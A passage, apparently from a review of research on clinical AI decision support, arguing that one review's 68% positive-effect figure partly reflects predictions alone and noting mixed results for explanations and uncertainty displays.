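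Ud Din and colleagues accepted either comparison when they counted effects on decisions. One of their examples of a positive result is the study of 35 neurosurgeons, in which the prediction alone produced nearly all of the gain. The review's 68% therefore partly reflects the benefit of predictions rather than explanations.

Strong and colleagues found that results were more mixed in the 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported better understanding or accuracy, and 22 reported that the format mattered, with some displays adding mental effort or encouraging overreliance. At least seven studies fall in both groups, so the same study could find both a benefit and a harm.
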